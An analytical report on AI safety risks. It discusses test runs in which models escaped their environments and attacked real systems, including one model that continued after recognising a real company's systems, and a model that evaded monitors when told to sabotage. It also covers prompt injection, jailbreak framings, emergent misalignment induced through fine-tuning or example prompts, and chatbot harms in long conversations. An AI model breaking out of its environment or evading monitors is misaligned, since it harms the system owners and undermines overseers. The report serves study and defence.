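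The formula in the first section leaves this risk out because it starts from the chance that someone with harmful intent gains access, and nobody involved in these tests meant any harm. A better estimate would multiply the number of test runs by the chance that a model gets out and by the harm it then does. Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate mostly reflects how the tests were set up, and four of the six runs came from the same scenario, so it can't predict the next failure. But a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests has to plan for rare events.

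Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. This seems fair for the runs where a model believed it was in a simulation, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising a real company's systems. Better instructions might have prevented some of the harm in either case, because Anthropic's prompt never told the models which systems were off limits.

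Developers still need to test models without safeguards to know what they can do, but the incidents mean such tests require more resources, because the test environment now needs security to match the model. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring every training run and test that used tools. It now does so for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

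The new system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That might have been fast enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, if the monitors had recognised it. OpenAI has found that Astra can sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

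OpenAI also built a simulation from the hardest problems in the test that had led to the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned in Astra's system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

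Outside investigators have had limited time to check these accounts. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would require much more, with investigators running the models themselves, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Anthropic has been discussing a review in which METR would get all the transcripts and could question the models involved.

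## Users who shape the model's inputs

Security engineers distinguish the user a program serves from an attacker who sends it hostile input. This distinction is usually easy to make in ordinary software. If an attacker tampers with a document and a user opens it, the program should protect the user. A user who damages only their own files doesn't count as an attacker.

A language model's user writes most of the text that determines the next answer. That user can be a customer the developer wants to serve, an attacker it wants to stop, or the victim of a conversation that went wrong. Access barriers don't help, because users in all three roles already have the access they need. People disagree about whether harmful behaviour counts as a flaw in the model when nobody outside the conversation caused it.

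| Case | Who writes the decisive text | Who suffers | Attacker | Does security triage fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone plants text in material the model reads | A third party | The user, or the user's employer or contacts | The third party | Yes |
| A user wants help to harm others | The user | People outside the conversation | The user | Only if triage counts victims outside the session |
| A user in distress steers the conversation | The user, with the model's replies | The user | None | Poorly, since there is nobody to keep out |
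| A user or business changes the model's behaviour by accident | The user or the business | The user or the business's customers | None | Poorly, since nobody did anything hostile |

### Planted text

Prompt injection fits how security engineers think of an attack well, because the user has done nothing wrong and the attacker may get someone else's data. As Anthropic points out, an attacker who plants instructions on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, without choosing a target.

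The defences also resemble those in ordinary security. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Some products also have a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so a prompt injection that gets past the probes may still fail.

Each attack has a clear goal, so developers can measure progress. The security company Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models on 1,810 selected attacks involving coding, tools and computer use. OpenAI reports that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra.

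OpenAI also calls a user's own attempt to override the developer's instructions "direct" prompt injection. "Prompt injection" therefore covers both situations where the model should protect the user and situations where it should resist the user.

### Users who want to harm other people

Microsoft describes a "classic" jailbreak as an authorised user's attempt to extend their own powers over the system. This definition fits a user who gets a shopping assistant to write poetry, but like the vendors' rule about a user's own session, it leaves out victims who never used the system.

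When OpenAI monitors its own product, it treats some users as potential attackers even though they have crossed no security boundary. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it sends the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers. The reviewers can ban accounts, and OpenAI may tell the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

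Finding such users is hard because each message may look harmless. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent but the whole conversation can, and Astra did better than earlier models. Anthropic found a related weakness in Claude Opus 5 when a simulated user asked it to research how abusers groom children. The model assumed good intent and described the tactics in detail, as material for prevention. It refused later in the conversation, once the bad intent became clearer, but the user already had the earlier answers.

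A user can also spread a plan over several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs so that ChatGPT can consider them in a later chat. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

On difficult test cases that ran across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's share of safe responses rose by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. These gains mean little without the starting rate. If 52% is a relative gain, a model that started at 40% would end at about 61%, while one that started at 60% would end at about 91%.

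The method matters for triage because a person who reports only the last message of such a plan would be reporting an innocent question with an acceptable answer. Any flaw would be in how the model treats the messages in combination. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where an attacker could also split a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces.

### When a conversation harms the user

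Some users come to harm through conversations they steered themselves. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports on a suit by Matt and Maria Raine, who say ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, describes a man with bipolar disorder who claims ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking.

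Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs in such cases, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are all allegations, and no court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT caused the harm.

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, a weakness at issue in some of these cases. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages over a long period. OpenAI's statement doesn't establish what happened in any particular case.

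Chen's no-gain argument does not rule out these harms, even though people can already hurt themselves without a chatbot. The argument fits an administrator who disables a security feature, because the administrator had already decided to do it. A person in crisis may still be undecided, and a long conversation can strengthen or weaken an intention, so it may lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

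Refusal is also the wrong measure in many of these conversations. OpenAI gives the example of a user who, after two nights without sleep, says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The user hasn't asked for anything forbidden, but a model that responds with curiosity could reinforce the belief. A good answer would explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest.

OpenAI handles users at risk of self-harm differently from those who threaten others. In 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A system designed to catch attackers would tend to close a suicidal person's account, which might cut them off just when the product could direct them to help.

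### Testing whole conversations

Anthropic tests for failures that develop gradually over a conversation by having Claude Opus 4.6 play a user. Policy experts write the user's persona, aims and tactics. The table compares how often Opus 5 gave a harmless answer to a single risky message with how often it behaved appropriately throughout a conversation.

| Subject | API, no system prompt: single message | API, no system prompt: whole conversation | claude.ai: single message | claude.ai: whole conversation |
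|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.28% | 69% (±9 points) | 100% | 90% (±9 points) |
| Child safety | 100% | 86% (±4 points) | 100% | 99% (±2 points) |
| Election integrity | 100% | 91% (±4 points) | 100% | 91% (±5 points) |

On their own, the single-message scores show almost no problem with Opus 5 in any of these subjects. Part of the difference arises because longer conversations give the model more chances to fail. A model that answered safely 99.28% of the time, independently at each turn, would get through about 51 turns without a failure only about 69% of the time (0.9928^51 ≈ 0.69).

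That calculation is also only a rough guide because "appropriate" is a stricter standard than "harmless". For example, on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic's reviewers criticised replies that were too long for someone in distress, speculated about diagnoses, or agreed with a user's fears about seeking help. Each subject has its own marking scheme, so the rows are not comparable. Anthropic ran the tests without its production monitoring, which might have caught some failures.

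OpenAI also used simulated users to test Astra on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The conversations adapt to the model's answers, and OpenAI measures the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. That share can look much better than Anthropic's measure for the same behaviour. If each reply in a 40-reply conversation had an independent 99% chance of complying, only 67% of such conversations would contain no violation.

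Astra improved on Sol in all three subjects. The Decoder reports that compliance in suicide-related tests had earlier risen from 77% to 91% after an update to GPT-5. OpenAI also claimed over 95% reliability in longer, more difficult conversations. The company made these measurements itself on cases it chose, and it says the error rates on its difficult tests don't represent ordinary use. The percentages therefore can't be used to calculate the number of failures in real conversations.

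### Changing a model by accident

The suicide and self-harm results also show how a business can make a model less safe without meaning to. A company that builds a companionship app on the API without instructions like those Anthropic supplies on claude.ai may get behaviour closer to the 69% score than to the 90% score. This can happen even if the company removed no safeguards and did not know that the better results depended on a prompt.

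Role instructions can have a similar effect. Anthropic found that Opus 5's failures across several subjects were concentrated in requests presented as a mock-up, fiction or role-play. A user might choose such a framing to get past refusals, but a games company would use it to write a villain.

Stored memory lets one chat affect later ones. OpenAI's safety summaries use this to make later answers safer. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. A summary that is wrong about a user could make the model too cautious in later chats, and one that misses a warning sign could make a dangerous request look ordinary.

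Fine-tuning can change a model much more than its owner intended. Qi and colleagues showed that even harmless training data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect now called emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other things. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model had apparently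 learned more than how to write bad code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on wrong advice could also cause misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in subjects including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

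A business that assembles its training set carelessly might therefore damage its model even if the set contains nothing that a filter for harmful content would catch. If it tested the new model only on car maintenance, it would also miss the damage on other topics.

How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Wang and colleagues used synthetic answers, and the effect was much weaker with human-written data. Models trained on human-written data became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or had started out slightly misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, likewise found that fine-tuning on human-written stories about villains and domination did not reliably cause broad misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same material did. A company that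 generates its training data with another model has more reason to worry than one that trains on its old customer emails.

Repairing the damage also takes fairly little data once someone notices it. Wang and colleagues used 200 benign examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

### The same behaviour through a prompt

Emergent misalignment first appeared in models whose weights had changed, but researchers have since produced it with examples in the prompt, which requires no fine-tuning access. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes this method work.

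Researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight examples of reckless financial advice, then asked it 64 broad questions, many unrelated to money. In one version, the examples appeared as earlier answers from an assistant, with a space for the next answer. In the other, the same advice appeared as documents for the model to consult. Averaged over ten sets of examples, the first version produced misaligned answers 30 percentage points more often. With dangerous sports advice, the difference was 31.6 points, and documents alone produced misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

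One test question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. The model advised cutting off the person's social support and forcing them to adapt after it had read the examples as answers of the kind it gives. But when it had read the same text as documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

An explicit instruction to continue the style made documents harmful too, raising the misalignment rate for financial documents from zero to 68%. The instruction did no harm when the examples contained safe advice, so the misalignment required both bad examples and the instruction.

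The effect also varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 showed a weaker effect, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. A wider set of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the financial examples had the strongest effect when the prompt contained two to eight of them, and the effect weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often. Many-shot jailbreaking becomes more effective with more examples, so a test for one could miss the other.

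The prompt experiments took their financial and sports examples from datasets built to cause emergent misalignment through fine-tuning. On this evidence, the same material can produce broad bad behaviour through either prompting or fine-tuning, but only in some models. Nadaf studied a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters that becomes misaligned after fine-tuning, while the Qwen models in the prompt experiments mostly refused or became incoherent. A developer that finds emergent misalignment in a fine-tuned copy therefore has to test prompts on its own model before concluding that users can't reach the behaviour through prompting.

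Nadaf's results suggest why both routes can work. Before any fine-tuning, he compared the model's internal activations on the same text when it was attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one, and extracted a small set of directions from the comparison. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Apparently, the disposition existed before anyone trained the model on bad advice, and fine-tuning mostly brought it out.

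This evidence comes from a single model, and blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the method is not yet a practical defence. Nadaf also failed to reproduce Betley and colleagues' control in the model's answers, where code labelled as educational caused at least as much misalignment as the same code without the label.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. They found no such pattern when they prompted a model to adopt a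 bad persona.

Their result shows that similar-looking behaviour can have different internal causes. The cause makes no difference to a customer who receives the bad advice, but it does matter for defences, because a defence against one route may not stop the other. The result applies less directly to Liu and colleagues' experiment, because an instruction to play a character differs from a set of example answers. None of these studies compared example prompts and fine-tuning on the same susceptible model with the same questions, which would be the natural next experiment.

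### Rare events and large numbers

Without an attacker, the chance that somebody wants to cause harm is no longer a useful starting point for estimating risk. The number of users matters instead. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and each has a one in 100 million chance of a serious harmful event in a given week. Then

$$\text{expected events per week} = 1{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000} = 12$$

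That is more than 600 events a year, although no attacker took part and almost every user was safe. There are so many ordinary users that some encounter the rare failures an attacker would search for deliberately.

The one in 100 million is an invented figure, but breaking it down shows what a developer could change. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in crisis in a given week, one in 50 of those has a long conversation about it, the model fails in one such conversation in 20, and one failure in 100 leads to serious harm. Multiplying these gives

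$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

The developer has most control over the third term. Reducing failures from one conversation in 20 to one in 100 would cut the expected number of events from 12 a week to 2.4, though the change in failure rate might look minor in a table of test results.

A developer sampling ordinary use would need to simulate about 300 million user-weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such event, which is more than any realistic test could cover. By comparison, Anthropic's test of election conversations used 120 conversations. Developers therefore write test cases about people in crisis, which makes failures frequent enough to count, but they still have to guess how often real users get into the same situation.

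The calculation also doesn't show how many of those 12 people would have come to harm without the chatbot, or how many others it helped. Both numbers matter when deciding whether to offer the product, but they matter less when deciding whether to fix a known failure in long conversations, since a better answer would help either way.

### Whether these harms belong to security

A defender of triage by reach can accept everything above and still argue that these harms, though real, belong to product safety, which means making a product safe for people who use it normally, and not in the security queue. Similarly, a car maker fixes bad brakes and weak door locks in different departments without implying that the brakes don't matter.

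This division is practical partly because a security team needs reports it can reproduce. Google says that even a well-written report with a video may not be enough to reproduce a language model's behaviour. The behaviour may occur once in a hundred tries, or depend on an earlier part of the conversation, a system prompt or a slightly different version of the model. A failure that took a distressed user several weeks to reach would be even harder to reproduce, and no single patch would fix it.

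Product safety also needs different expertise. By August 2025, OpenAI was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced two measures that a vulnerability team would be unlikely to come up with. OpenAI planned to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to introduce parental controls.

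The defence is persuasive when one company builds the model, runs the product and has a safety team with the power to change both. Reports of prompt injection then go to the security team, dangerous requests to the abuse team, and conversations that harm the user to the product safety team. The main risk is that no team takes responsibility for a report, for example when an outsider finds a way to get the model to help plan violence over several chats. Public bounties mostly exclude such findings as jailbreaks, and private ones cover only harms the company has chosen.

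Responsibility is less clear when another business runs the product. Anthropic updated the claude.ai system prompt to deal with the weaknesses it found in Opus 5 and encourages API customers to adopt comparable safeguards. A large customer may do so, but a small one might have no safety staff and no sign that anything is wrong. At the rate in the calculation above, an app with 50,000 weekly users would average one serious event in about 38 years, but 24,000 such apps would together average 12 a week. Only the company supplying the model could see the pattern, and it would need reports from all the apps.

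Oversight has a wider gap when fine-tuning makes a model less safe by accident. The developer ran its safety tests before the business changed the model, and the business may test only whether the new version does its job. Under the European rules that Gomes describes, people who modify a model slightly take on none of the developer's obligations. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can test the finished model on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning before handing it over, but if the weights are open, only the business is in a position to run those tests.

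Another experiment by Liu and colleagues caused harm that would be hard to attribute to any team. They let Gemini retrieve documents from a collection where half the documents gave harmful advice, then asked it questions on the same topic. When they presented the documents as evidence in the prompt, 1.0% of the answers about finance and 2.6% of those about sports were unsafe. When they told the model to continue in the documents' style, these figures rose to 18.8% and 54.5%.

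A business could create this situation by pointing its assistant at a poor collection of articles and asking it to match their tone. A filter for prompt injection wouldn't catch this, because the articles contain no hidden instructions. The instruction about tone is harmless on its own, and the model's developer never sees the combination. Separate tests used attacks that told the model to continue harmful examples. Adding a system message that marked the examples as untrusted evidence reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero in 105 trials of each kind. Such a message would be easy to add, but somebody first has to know that the assistant needs it.
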